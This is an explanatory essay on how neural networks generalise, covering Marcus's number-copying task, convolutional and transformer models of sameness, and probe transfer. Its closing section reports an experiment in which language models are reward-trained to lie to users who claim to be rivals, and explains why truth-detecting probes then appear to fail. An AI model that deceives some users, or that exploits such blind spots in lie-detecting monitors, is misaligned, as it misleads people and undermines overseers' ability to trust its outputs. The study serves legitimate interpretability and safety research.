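A weight's gradient is the error signal at its output multiplied by the activity of its input. If x₅ is 0 in every training example, the gradient for every weight from the fifth input is 0, however large the error is, so those weights keep their random starting values throughout training. The same holds for the first layer of a deeper network, where the error signal comes from the layers above. Some training methods shrink all weights a little at each step, which changes the unused ones but adds no information about the task.

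Suppose the network has trained on all 16 even numbers until its error is zero. For these numbers, it copies the first four digits and outputs 0 for the fifth. Let the untrained weights from the fifth input to the five outputs be 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. For the input 00011, the outputs are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. A cutoff of 0.5 turns these into 00010, so the network has subtracted 1 from an odd number. Other starting weights could have changed other digits too.

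Coding the digits as −1 and +1 would not help, because the fifth input would still be constant during training. It would be −1 in every example, so training could determine only the difference bⱼ − wⱼ₅. Many pairs of bⱼ and wⱼ₅ give the same difference but produce different answers when the input changes to +1. The effect of a constant input cannot be separated from that of the constant bⱼ, just as the effects of colour and shape cannot be separated in the red-square pictures.

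The fifth output unit's target is always 0, so training pushes its output towards 0 whatever the input. Corrections to the other four outputs do not affect its weights. According to Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Marcus later called this limitation training independence, because the network learns each set of weights separately.

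### From the failure to "no abstract rule"

Critics of neural networks have drawn a strong conclusion from such failures. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A learner that has the rule "copy every digit" gives the right answer for odd numbers.
2. The trained network gives the wrong answer for odd numbers.
3. The network therefore does not have the rule.
4. Every standard network fails in this way, so standard networks cannot learn abstract rules.

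Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 1 holds only if the new item reaches the part of the learner that applies the rule and that part can still produce the answer. In animal research both conditions usually hold. For example, an infant who hears "wo" has already been processing speech for seven months. The syllable is new, but the infant's auditory system can already distinguish it from "fe" and respond in the same way when it comes again.

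A one-hot code removes this advantage. If a network receives all three syllables at once and has separate weights for each position, the two "wo" syllables in "wo fe wo" reach the hidden layer through different sets of untrained weights. They produce unrelated patterns there, so even a perfect detector of matching patterns in a later layer would find no match.

The recurrent network instead uses the same input weights at every time step, so both occurrences of "wo" arrive through them. But to predict the second one, the network has to switch on the output unit for "wo", which training has pushed towards 0 on every example. Both networks would answer wrongly whether or not some layer had learned a general rule, so their failure is not evidence that the rule is missing.

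The conclusion can still be true. The small number-copying network contains four separate connections that each copy one digit, and nothing in it corresponds to copying in general. A researcher can see this from its weights without running the test. Step 4 is an even larger inference, from what networks do with one kind of input code to what they can learn.

### What the comparison with people establishes

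Marcus has a good answer to part of this criticism. He was arguing against eliminative connectionism, the view that networks can explain human thought without symbols or variables, and he was judging networks as models of people. If people extend a relation to new items and a model does not, the model is wrong about people, whatever the reason for its failure. The one-hot codes were also already in use in influential models of the time, which had one unit per word or per family member, so a new word or a new cousin would have needed a new unit.

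He also distinguished what a network can represent from what it learns. He never denied that a network with suitable weights can copy all 32 numbers, but he claimed that training on the even numbers does not produce those weights. The derivation proves this for standard networks with these input codes, and his later critics accept it.

The evidence from people is weaker, because an adult who copies 11111 has seen the digit 1 at the end of many numbers. The test item is outside the task's training space but well within that person's experience. Mitchell and Bowers suggest replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols that differ at each position and scrambling their order in the output, so that "!h*7@" might correspond to "8j?:y". They expect people to have much more difficulty with an unseen symbol in this version, because nothing would indicate which output belongs to it. The original task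 is already like this for a standard network, since nothing in its design connects the fifth input with the fifth output.

The infant results are also disputed. McClelland and Plaut (1999) replied that the findings have no bearing on whether infants learn abstract rules, and described how statistical learning might explain them. In later experiments, Marcus (2007) found that infants extracted such patterns from speech but not from tones, instrument sounds or animal sounds. Infants who first heard the pattern in speech could then recognise it in the other sounds. Their success therefore depends on the kind of sound as well as the pattern, which is hard to explain if they apply a general rule to anything they hear.

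A trained auditory system gives each new syllable a usable code, but this cannot fully explain the infants' success, because they still have to notice that the first and third syllables match. Researchers can compare networks with infants more fairly by giving a network usable codes for new items too, or by building it so that new inputs share weights with old ones.

### Sharing weights between old and new inputs

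Mitchell and Bowers changed the network and kept the silent inputs. They compared a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pair of units, with a convolutional one, which applies the same filter at every position. For the copying task, the shared weight w₀ connects each input digit to the output digit in the same place. Its gradient is the sum over all five places,

∂E/∂w₀ = Σ (yⱼ − tⱼ) × xⱼ.

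The fifth place contributes nothing in training because x₅ is 0, but the other four places adjust the weight that the fifth place also uses.

Both networks had five inputs, five outputs and no hidden units. Mitchell and Bowers trained them on the 16 even numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones, counting an answer as correct only if all five digits were right. They averaged the results over 100 runs with different starting weights.

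They then adapted the method to ABA and ABB sentences. Here the network had to name the pattern, not predict the next syllable. There were 12 syllables, 32 training sentences and four test sentences made of unseen syllables. The results for both tasks were:

| Task and network | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Copying numbers, fully connected | 100% | 12% |
| Copying numbers, convolutional | 100% | 100% |
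| ABA or ABB, fully connected | 100% | 45% |
| ABA or ABB, convolutional | 100% | 100% |

For the sentences, Mitchell and Bowers treated the syllables like positions in a picture. Each syllable has three inputs, which record whether it occurs first, second and third. In "wo fe wo", the inputs for "wo" are 1, 0, 1 and those for "fe" are 0, 1, 0. In "wo fe fe", they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1. The network applies the same two filters to every syllable and passes on only the highest score from each filter.

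The weights 1, −1, 1 would serve as an ABA filter and −1, 1, 1 as an ABB filter. For "wo fe wo", the ABA filter gives 2 for "wo" and −1 for "fe", while the ABB filter gives 0 and 1. The highest scores are 2 for ABA and 1 for ABB, so the network outputs ABA. For "wo fe fe", the highest scores are 1 and 2, so it outputs ABB.

### Did training supply the rule, or the designers?

The convolutional network gives "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" identical outputs even before training, when its weights are random. Its filters treat all syllables alike, and taking the highest score discards which syllable produced it. Any network of this design that labels the training sentences correctly must therefore label new ones correctly. Mitchell and Bowers restarted every run that failed to reach 100% on the training sentences, so the 100% on the test follows from the design and adds no separate evidence about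 what the network learned.

Training determined that the same syllable in first and third place means ABA, and that the operation on digits is copying rather than, for example, changing every 0 to 1. But the designers built in the rule's independence from particular syllables and positions, which is what Marcus's tests examine. In the number task, they also excluded the competing answer, which is to copy the first four digits and always put 0 in the last place, because a network that treats all places alike cannot do this.

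Marcus had anticipated a result of this kind. He suggested that an architecture that implements operations on symbols might avoid the limitation, and he required his opponents to show that a successful network did not itself implement such operations. Mitchell and Bowers accept a similarity, describing algebraic rules and weight sharing as two ways to make a system work the same way whichever word fills a place. But they did not invent convolution to solve these tasks. It predates Marcus's number task by almost two decades and is now standard in networks for images. The experiment refutes the common assumption that networks can generalise only to inputs that share active units with the training examples, but it does not show that a network can learn by itself which inputs to treat alike.

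### Input codes that leave no unit silent

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, kept a standard network but changed how its inputs were encoded. They represented each item as a vector of random numbers, so every item activates every input unit. A new item then produces a new pattern of activity across units whose weights training has already adjusted.

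In the first experiment, a network with 100 hidden units received two items, each coded by ten numbers, and had to classify them as the same or different. The test items were completely different from the training items. The network did better than chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after more than 1,000 examples. Each item had its own weights into the hidden layer, so nothing in the network's design treated the two alike.

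Geiger and colleagues also show how such a network could compute equality. For items a and b with n numbers each, two hidden units can compare each pair of corresponding numbers. One computes max(0, aᵢ − bᵢ) and the other max(0, bᵢ − aᵢ), and together they give the absolute difference. The sum of all these units,

D = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|,

is 0 if the items are identical and above 0 if they differ. This works for items the network has never met, because the formula contains no reference to any particular item. It proves only that suitable weights exist. The accuracy on new items is the evidence that training finds weights that work about as well.

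The researchers also trained a recurrent network on ABA sequences without showing it any counterexamples. A conventional output layer, with one unit per item, would never predict an item it had not trained on. The researchers instead had the network produce a vector and used the training or test item with the closest vector as its prediction. This removed both the silent inputs and the suppressed outputs, and the network learned to continue sequences of new items correctly.

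In a third task, a network had to judge whether two pairs show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. The researchers took a network trained only on simple equality and applied it first to each pair and then to the two results. It solved the task with no further training. This shows that the network's comparison also works on internal patterns, but not that the network would find this use on its own, because the researchers decided how to reuse it.

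Marcus could reply, correctly, that these tests no longer go beyond the training space, since every input unit has been active across its range. For that reason, a failure would now count as evidence against the network. Similarity remains a possible confound, as in the animal tests. Each item in the ABA experiment had only two numbers, so a test item could easily lie close to a training item. A classifier that copies the answer for the most similar training example would be a useful control. Random vectors also give the network items that are already separate, while pictures require it to find the objects before it can compare them.

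### Measuring how fast a network learns the new items

If the inputs have to stay inactive during training, a researcher can then train the network on the new items and measure how long it takes to learn them. *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (Huang, Huebner and Willits, 2022) used this method with coloured shapes made of one to four squares on an 8 × 8 grid, with the background set to 0. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to name each object's shape, size and colour.

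Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on objects in only the top or only the bottom half of the grid. The networks learned to identify shape, size and colour perfectly in that half but performed at chance on all three in the other half, as the zero gradient predicts. The researchers then trained these networks on the whole grid and compared them with ten that started from random weights. Some of the pretrained networks identified shapes in the new half perfectly within 100,000 training steps, while those that started from random weights took at least 600,000. The corresponding figures for size were 40,000 and 60,000. The two groups did not differ significantly on colour, because both learned it within 20,000 steps.

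Huang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained networks already represented the shapes and only had to connect the new inputs to those representations. They argue that networks that had memorised links between particular pixels and labels would have had no advantage in the new half.

The pretrained network may learn faster only because its output weights are larger, even if its hidden units represent nothing useful about shape. The error signal for a hidden unit is the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by the weight from the hidden unit to that output. All weights started between −0.01 and 0.01, so the signal that adjusts the input weights is weak in an untrained network and can be stronger in a pretrained one. To test this explanation, a control group could train first on the same pictures with randomly assigned shape names.

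An earlier study by Willits, which Huang and colleagues summarise, made a better comparison. Willits trained a recurrent network on a syllable pattern, then briefly on new syllables. The network learned the new sequences much faster when they followed the old pattern than when they broke it. Larger weights should help with both kinds of sequence, so the difference is evidence that the network had learned something about the pattern. Willits also found strong inhibitory connections to the output units for new syllables, which had prevented the network from expressing the pattern in the original test.

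Outputs had the same effect in Huang and colleagues' second experiment, which left one of the nine shapes out of training. The networks then named that shape correctly 0% of the time, because the output for its name had never been the right answer. They still named the colour and size of objects with that shape perfectly, so their failure to name the shape did not mean that they could not process the objects.

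### New nouns from pictures alone

Researchers can also train a new item's connections on examples that do not reveal the answer to the test. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, did this with grammatical number in two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes text and images. They tested whether the model's representation of singular and plural depends on the words that usually accompany a noun, such as "is" and "are".

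A language model stores an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that it uses as input. Studdiford and Misra added two random embeddings for the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs". The model treated each noun as a single unit and had no access to its spelling, so it could not use the final "s". They then trained these two embeddings and kept every other weight fixed.

In the picture condition, the model saw 15 pictures of one invented creature with captions such as "Look at the wug", and 15 pictures of several creatures with the same captions but "wugs" in place of "wug". Nothing else in the captions indicated number. The text condition had no pictures, but the sentences themselves showed the number, as in "The wugs shook their tails". The test used text alone and measured whether the model gave a higher probability to "The tiny wugs jump" than to "The tiny wugs jumps". Some of the 2,800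 sentence pairs had up to three nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb.

Both models did better than chance in both conditions but worse than with real nouns, and their accuracy fell with more intervening nouns. To see what had changed, Studdiford and Misra took the difference between the average embeddings of 500 singular nouns and their 500 plurals, and measured how far the new embeddings moved along that direction. In the smaller model, pictures moved "wug" by 0.164 towards the singular nouns and "wugs" by 0.118 towards the plural ones. Text moved them in the same directions, by 0.088 and 0.051.

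The researchers also changed the model's internal activity with methods they had fitted to sentences about real nouns. These interventions had the expected effects on the new nouns as well, and the effects did not differ significantly between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text. This makes an entirely separate mechanism for the picture nouns unlikely, though the two kinds of noun may not work identically.

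Studdiford and Misra acknowledge that similarity still plays a part, because the new nouns succeed by becoming more like known singular or plural nouns. These models use the same embedding to read a word and to predict it. Training a model to predict "wugs" for a picture of several creatures therefore probably moves the word's embedding towards those of other nouns that fit such pictures, and the model's existing weights for verb agreement then apply to it. But the nouns resemble each other in number rather than in spelling or surrounding words, as they would if the model had a common code for number. Both models belong to one family and the tests were only in English, so other models may behave differently.

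## Whether vision networks learn the relation of sameness

Geiger and colleagues' networks learned to compare items given as lists of numbers, but researchers long doubted that vision networks could learn to compare objects in a picture. Newer networks and training methods have produced better results.

### Why no single object gives the answer

In the usual task, a network sees a picture of two objects and answers "same" or "different". If every object appears equally often in both kinds of picture, no property of a single object predicts the answer. Adding up evidence from the two objects does not help either. Suppose a network gives the left object a score L and the right object a score R, and answers "same" if L + R is above zero. For any two shapes A and B,

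L(A) + R(A) + L(B) + R(B) = L(A) + R(B) + L(B) + R(A).

The left side is the total score for the two "same" pictures, and the right side is the total for the two "different" ones. If both "same" pictures score above zero, at least one "different" picture must too. The network therefore has to combine the objects non-linearly, for example by measuring the size of the difference between them.

Low-level cues can still reveal whether two objects are the same. When the objects are exact copies, the picture contains a repeated pattern, which a classifier can detect without finding either object. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Adding a copy of a shape d pixels away multiplies the strength of each wave by 2|cos(πfd)|, where f is the number of cycles per pixel along the line between the copies. This produces regular stripes in the spectrum, whatever the shape. *Evaluating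 the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a method that used the strengths of these waves to solve many same/different problems after training on only 20 pictures. But the stripes become irregular if one copy is larger or rotated, so a classifier that relies on them has learned to detect exact repetition, which is narrower than sameness.

### Early failures, 2018 to 2023

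The first results, now superseded, came from convolutional networks with ordinary training. Many of the experiments used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a 2011 collection of 23 problems drawn in simple black outlines on a white background. In Problem 1, the task is to decide whether two shapes are identical apart from their position.

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine networks with two, four or six convolutional layers on each of a set of spatial and same/different problems. The networks learned many of the spatial problems well, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did worse on every same/different problem and were close to chance on some. According to the magazine article *Same or Different?* (Nautilus, 2021), the networks were at most 75% accurate on new same/different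 pictures from the same source as the training pictures.

The SVRT problems differ in their images as well as their rules, so Ricci and colleagues made pictures that they could label by either kind of rule. Each picture contained small squares filled with black and white pixels. One rule labeled a picture by whether two squares were identical, and the other by whether the squares lay side by side or one above the other. They varied the size of the squares, the number of squares and the size of the picture. For every setting, they trained new networks on 20 million pictures each, in ten runs with different starting weights.

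The networks learned the spatial rule in every run. With the same/different rule, accuracy stayed at chance in more than half the runs once the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide. In the runs where the networks did learn the rule, accuracy fell as the pictures grew or contained more squares. Nautilus reports that enlarging the shapes also lowered accuracy, but Ricci and colleagues found no effect of the squares' size. Networks that memorised individual patterns should have had great trouble with larger squares, because a 3 × 3 square has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns and a 7 × 7 square has 2⁴⁹.

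Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned templates that subtract one region of the picture from another. Each template works for only one relative position of the two squares. Two non-overlapping 4 × 4 squares can have about 6,400 relative positions in a 60-pixel picture and about 62,000 in a 180-pixel one. On this account, the networks could compare patterns they had never seen, but had to learn the comparison again for each relative position.

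These experiments measured how easily networks learn, not how well a trained network transfers. They suggest that part of the difficulty was in separating the objects. In follow-up work by the same group, the difficulty disappeared when the network received each item through a separate input channel. *SpatialSim* likewise reports that networks had less difficulty when they received each shape separately.

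Many people nevertheless took the results to mean that networks without feedback connections cannot learn sameness. Funke, Borowski and colleagues examined this claim in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Their 50-layer network exceeded 90% accuracy on the SVRT task. In 2019, other researchers had already passed 95% on four SVRT problems, using deep networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 400,000 pictures. One of the four was problem 20, where the task is to judge whether one shape is a mirror image of the other. Ricci and colleagues' best network had stayed near chance on that problem after a million pictures, while people needed about six to learn it.

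Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers objected that the test pictures in these successes came from the same source as the training pictures. They trained four networks on versions of problem 1 and tested them on other kinds of shape. According to Nautilus, thickening the outline from one pixel to two often reduced accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), Puebla and Bowers write that the networks tended to succeed on irregular and regular shapes that looked like the training pictures, and to fail on lines and arrows.

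Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, found similar failures for several relations. They used AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the much deeper ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet. For the same/different task, they generated 20,000 pictures from 20 rounded shapes in varying sizes and positions, and kept a fifth for validation. AlexNet reached 82.2% on the validation pictures, but only 58% on new shapes of the same kind and 50% on rectangles, where it classified every pair as "same". ResNet-50 reached only 56.0% in validation.

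AlexNet's score of 58% may be due to chance, because it comes from 60 pictures, and guessing on that many gives a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The 20 shapes also form only 20 "same" pairs and 190 "different" ones, few enough for a network to memorise. Monkeys and pigeons trained on small sets of pictures also failed to transfer what they had learned. But six students who saw 150 of the training pictures, with feedback, were about as accurate on the new shapes and rectangles as at the end of training. The students had a lifetime of visual experience, but they needed only those few examples to learn which relation mattered.

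Another task was to judge whether a dot lay in the polygon with more sides. Networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but fell to chance on polygons with six to ten, while people transferred fully. The new polygons were also harder to tell apart. In regular polygons, the corners widen from 60° to 90° between three and four sides, but only from 140° to 144° between nine and ten. The networks may therefore have failed because they lacked the relation "more sides" or because they could no longer distinguish the polygons.

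### How pretrained transformers compare two objects

Vision transformers divide a picture into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, units called attention heads copy information from some patches to others, so the network can compare two distant objects directly. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained several such networks further on 6,400 pictures of two objects, using 16 shapes and 16 colours. The objects counted as "same" only if they matched in both shape and colour. They varied the pixel values within each colour so that a network could not succeed by comparing single pixels.

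They also set a harder task, relational matching, which is a version with pictures of Geiger and colleagues' task of judging whether two pairs show the same relation. A further test of the simple task used photorealistic pictures of three-dimensional objects on a table, without any additional training. The results depended heavily on what the network had learned beforehand:

| Earlier training | Same/different, new pictures | Same/different, photorealistic pictures | Relational matching, new pictures |
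|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (400 million images) | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 (142 million images) | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet (14.2 million images) | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| None | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

All four networks scored well above chance on new pictures in the simple task, but only CLIP transferred to the photorealistic ones. A version of CLIP with larger patches scored 95.8% on simple pictures whose shapes and colours were all new.

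To find out how CLIP solves the task, Lepori and colleagues measured where its attention heads take information from. In the first half of the network, the heads mostly combine patches within one object. Around the sixth of its twelve layers, they begin to combine patches from different objects. In relational matching, the network compares the objects within each pair before it compares the pairs, as one would expect if it first classifies each pair as same or different and then compares the results.

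Attention shows only where information could flow, so the researchers also changed the network's representations directly. They took a picture of two objects that differed in one property, such as colour, and found the part of the representation that encoded it. They then replaced this part in one object with the corresponding part from another picture, so that the two objects matched. In the early layers, this usually changed the network's answer from "different" to "same". It worked for shape and colour separately, which suggests that the network stores them separately and uses both. From the fifth layer on, it no longer worked, presumably because the network had already compared the objects.

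The researchers also tested whether the comparison works for any content. They gave both objects the same new colour or shape code, or two different ones, and checked whether the network's answer changed to match. It usually did when they made the new codes by adding the codes of real objects, and did so less reliably when they averaged those codes instead. It rarely did when they drew each number in a code separately from its usual range, and never did when the numbers were entirely random.

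CLIP seems to compare objects within the space of shapes and colours it has learned, including new mixtures of them. The comparison does not work on just any two lists of numbers. Its failure with entirely random numbers is weak evidence of this on its own, because such codes may be far outside the range that later layers can process. The poor result with numbers from the usual range is stronger evidence, since only their combination was unusual.

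For relational matching, Lepori and colleagues trained linear probes to read from CLIP's representations whether a pair of objects was "same" or "different". They then added the probe's "different" direction to the representation of a "same" pair. In the fifth layer, this reliably made CLIP treat the pair as different, whatever objects it contained, while adding the direction that already matched the pair had little effect. At that layer, CLIP therefore represents the relation in the same way across different objects and uses that representation. In later layers, the probe could still read the relation accurately, but changing it mostly no longer affected CLIP's answer.

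The two-stage pattern does not guarantee success. DINOv2 showed a similar pattern of attention on the photorealistic pictures but performed at chance on them. Its heads passed information between the objects, but this did not enable the network to determine whether they matched.

### The same architecture under different training

CLIP differs from the early networks in both architecture and training, so its success does not show which of them mattered. Lepori and colleagues separated the two by training transformers from scratch on 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. They added two training goals. One rewarded the network for storing shape and colour in separate parts of the representation, and the other for attending within objects first and between them later. They tested the networks on new pictures and on combinations of shape and colour absent from training:

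| Added goals | Same/different, new pictures | Same/different, new combinations | Relational matching, new pictures | Relational matching, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate storage | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Ordered attention | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

The architecture is the same in every row. Either goal is enough for the simple task, but relational matching needs both.

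Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained the small convolutional networks of 2018 in a different way. They used ten kinds of picture, including the original SVRT outlines and Puebla and Bowers's lines and arrows. After ordinary training on all ten kinds, the networks mostly performed at chance, even on new pictures of those kinds.

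The researchers then used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well from a few examples. In each round, the network receives pictures of only one kind: 4 to 10 labelled practice pictures and three more for evaluation. A copy of the network first takes a learning step on the practice pictures,

φ = θ − α∇L_practice(θ),

where θ stands for the original weights, φ for the copy's new weights, α for the size of the step and ∇L_practice for the gradient of the error on the practice pictures. Training then adjusts θ so that the copy makes fewer errors on the evaluation pictures. For a small step, the copy's error on these pictures is approximately

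L_eval(φ) ≈ L_eval(θ) − α ∇L_eval(θ) · ∇L_practice(θ).

The last term lowers the error when the two gradients point in similar directions, that is, when learning from the practice pictures also helps with the others. A correction that fits the corners of one shape will rarely help with the other pictures. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the term therefore favours abstract features such as sameness.

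The meta-trained network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on new pictures of all ten kinds. The researchers then left one kind out of training at a time and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven kinds and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. It was lowest for lines, but still consistently above chance. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which are both deeper networks, had been at chance on lines in Puebla and Bowers's tests.

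Gupta and colleagues used the same pictures for both training methods and describe the algorithm as the only difference. But the main learning rate also differed, at 0.001 for ordinary training and 0.0001 for meta-learning, so better settings might have improved the ordinary networks. Depth also mattered, since a meta-trained network with only two convolutional layers stayed at chance on most kinds of picture.

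Even so, these experiments weaken the case for concluding that an architecture cannot learn sameness because one network failed to. A different training method repaired much of the failure in a network of the kind that had failed in 2018, although Nautilus reported in 2021 that Puebla and the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone thought neither more data nor cleverer training would fix the problem. The early results therefore depended on the training as well as the architecture. There were already signs of this in Ricci and colleagues' data, where networks with the same design and the same kind of training data learned in some runs and stayed at chance in others, depending on their starting weights.

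### Networks designed to compare

Another approach is to build comparison into the network. Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imitated eye movements. Their model finds the place in a picture that differs most from its surroundings, such as a corner, and records a close-up view and its location. It then masks that place and moves to the next one. A further network, the Abstractor, combines the views and locations. In simplified form, its output for view i is

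outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the location of view j and the weight aᵢⱼ depends on how views i and j compare. What the views look like affects only the weights, so the later layers receive information about which places match but not directly about the shapes there.

Kolner and colleagues trained the model on the original SVRT outlines and tested it on 13 new distributions of shapes. Its average accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 71.2% for a ResNet. Both the Abstractor and the glimpses contributed to this result. The Abstractor scored 66.2% without glimpses, and an ordinary transformer scored 76.3% with glimpses and 50.0% without them. The full model was weakest on straight lines and rectangles, where two different shapes can produce very similar close-up views.

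Networks can also be tested on new relations instead of new shapes. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, trained four networks to recognise 35 rules in rows of three panels, such as "constant number" or an increase in size. They then tested the networks on five rules left out of training, which could include "constant shape". A network was correct on a trial if its representation of a sample row was closer to that of a row with the same rule than to that of a row with a different one. All four networks, including ResNet-50, did better than chance. The best, which applies one shared module to every attribute, had an error rate of 26.8% on a set of trials, compared with 27.0% for 25 people on the same trials. The same rules also tended to be difficult for both. But the network had trained on 400,000 rows, while the people had no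 training on the rules.

### Choosing the relation over familiar objects

Current models that process pictures and text can often apply relations without any training on the task. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two rows of shapes with the same pattern, such as small, large, small, and gave both rows the same nonsense name. The models then had to choose which of two other rows also had that name. One kept the pattern but used new objects, while the other reused the old objects in a different pattern.

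The task has no correct answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time. GPT-5.4-mini chose it only 32% of the time and more often chose the familiar objects, but it chose the pattern 83% of the time when the prompt told it to think step by step. Its low rate without that instruction therefore does not show that it was unable to detect the pattern.

Minegishi and colleagues also compared the internal representations of openly available models. Early layers represented rows with the same objects as similar, while late layers represented rows with the same pattern as similar, so matching by object and matching by pattern appear to compete inside the model. Small random changes to colours and sizes made the models choose the pattern less often, even though every object kept its category. The share of pattern choices fell from about 75% to 50% in the smaller Gemma-4-E4B,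 but only from about 100% to 92% in the larger Gemma-4-26B. Surface features therefore still influence the choice, though less in larger models.

### What a sceptic can still say

The successful networks may not have learned sameness from the task. CLIP had already trained on 400 million images, and nobody knows how many of them showed matching objects or had captions describing objects as matching. Those of Lepori and colleagues' networks that lacked such pretraining needed extra training goals to guide how they organised shape, colour and attention. Kolner and colleagues built the comparison of views into their model, much as Mitchell and Bowers built in the equal treatment of syllables. These results show that a network can represent sameness, but give less evidence that it would discover the relation by itself.

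Meta-learning is less open to this objection, because nothing in the network's design favours comparison. But the network may be trained on a few labelled pictures of each new kind of shape before it is tested, so it could be adapting quickly to each kind instead of applying one relation to all of them. Measuring its accuracy before this extra training would help to distinguish the two.

The sceptic can also apply the standard from animal research, which requires equal accuracy on new and trained items. CLIP nearly meets this standard in the simple task. After training on only 32 combinations, the version with larger patches scored 98.5% on new pictures of them and 98.0% on entirely new shapes and colours. In relational matching, the corresponding scores were 98.3% and 86.2%. The network might apply the relation less reliably to new objects or represent the objects themselves less accurately,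 but these scores don't show which.

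## Why a probe can fail when the network has the category

Researchers often train a probe in one setting and test it in another. If it fails in the second, they may infer that the network lacks the category. This matters in practice because some researchers hope to use probes on language models as lie detectors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites two studies in which such probes fell to an AUROC of about 0.37, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. In one study the models had been trained further, and in the other the prompts told them to deceive. These scores alone don't show that the models had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

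A probe can fail in a new setting even when the network represents the category, because the probe's direction depends on its training data as well as on the network. The experimenter chose those data, and the probe may have learned a direction from them that works only in the setting they came from.

### A probe that inverts outside its training data

Consider a layer with two units. With y for shape (+1 for squares) and s for colour (+1 for red), as before, the average activity of each group of pictures is

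z = a·y + b·s, with a = (1, 0) and b = (1.5, 1).

An experimenter trains a probe only on red squares and blue circles, so y = s in every example. The probe uses the difference between the two averages as its direction, which is (2.5, 1) − (−2.5, −1) = (5, 2). The table compares its scores, where a positive score means "square", with those of a probe that points along (1, −1.5):

| Group | Average activity | Score along (5, 2) | Score along (1, −1.5) |
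|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | (2.5, 1) | 14.5 | 1 |
| Blue circles | (−2.5, −1) | −14.5 | −1 |
| Blue squares | (−0.5, −1) | −4.5 | 1 |
| Red circles | (0.5, 1) | 4.5 | −1 |

The trained probe correctly classifies the two groups it was trained on and misclassifies the other two. The second direction classifies all four correctly because it is perpendicular to b, so colour doesn't affect its output. Shape has the same code in both colours here, with an abstraction score of 1, so the errors come from the probe and its training data.

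A better training method could not have corrected this, because both directions separate the two training groups, and the one that distinguishes the shapes in every group, (1, −1.5), separates them less well. Each training average is 0.55 from the boundary along (1, −1.5) and 2.69 along (5, 2). If individual pictures scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, (1, −1.5) classifies about 87% of them correctly and (5, 2) classifies nearly all of them correctly.

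The general case shows when the inversion occurs. When y = s in training, the probe points along a + b. In the two remaining groups, s = −y and the average activity is y(a − b), so the score is proportional to

y (a + b)·(a − b) = y (|a|² − |b|²).

The probe gives reversed answers if the layer codes colour more strongly than shape, regardless of the angle between the two codes. Here |a|² is 1 for shape and |b|² is 3.25 for colour. If shape had the stronger code, a probe trained on the same flawed set would have transferred.

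Adding the missing groups helps only if the training method can use them. With equal numbers of all four groups, the difference between the average square and the average circle is (2, 0). A probe along this direction still misclassifies blue squares and red circles. A method that maximizes the gap between the two classes finds the direction (1, −1.5) exactly.

### A language model that lies to rivals

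Jayabahu produced the same kind of inversion in language models with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival. The reward was -1 for lying to an ally and -2 for telling a rival the truth. After training, the model lied to rivals on every trial. It answered with a single letter, and each prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1 so that no letter always stood for the same bit.

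With allies, the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are always identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Training a probe on ally trials to read the true bit produces exactly the same probe as training it to read the prescribed answer. With rivals the two labels are opposites, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

This follows from the labels alone, so a probe that scores near 0 as a truth detector detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly.

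Jayabahu compared probes trained on ally trials with probes trained on both kinds, and tested all of them on new rival trials. These are the AUROCs for the true bit at the final layer:

| Model after reward training | Behaviour towards rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on ally and rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (average of three runs) | lies every time | 0.006 | 1.000 |
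| Llama-3.1-8B | lies every time | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | lies almost every time | 0.023 | 1.000 |
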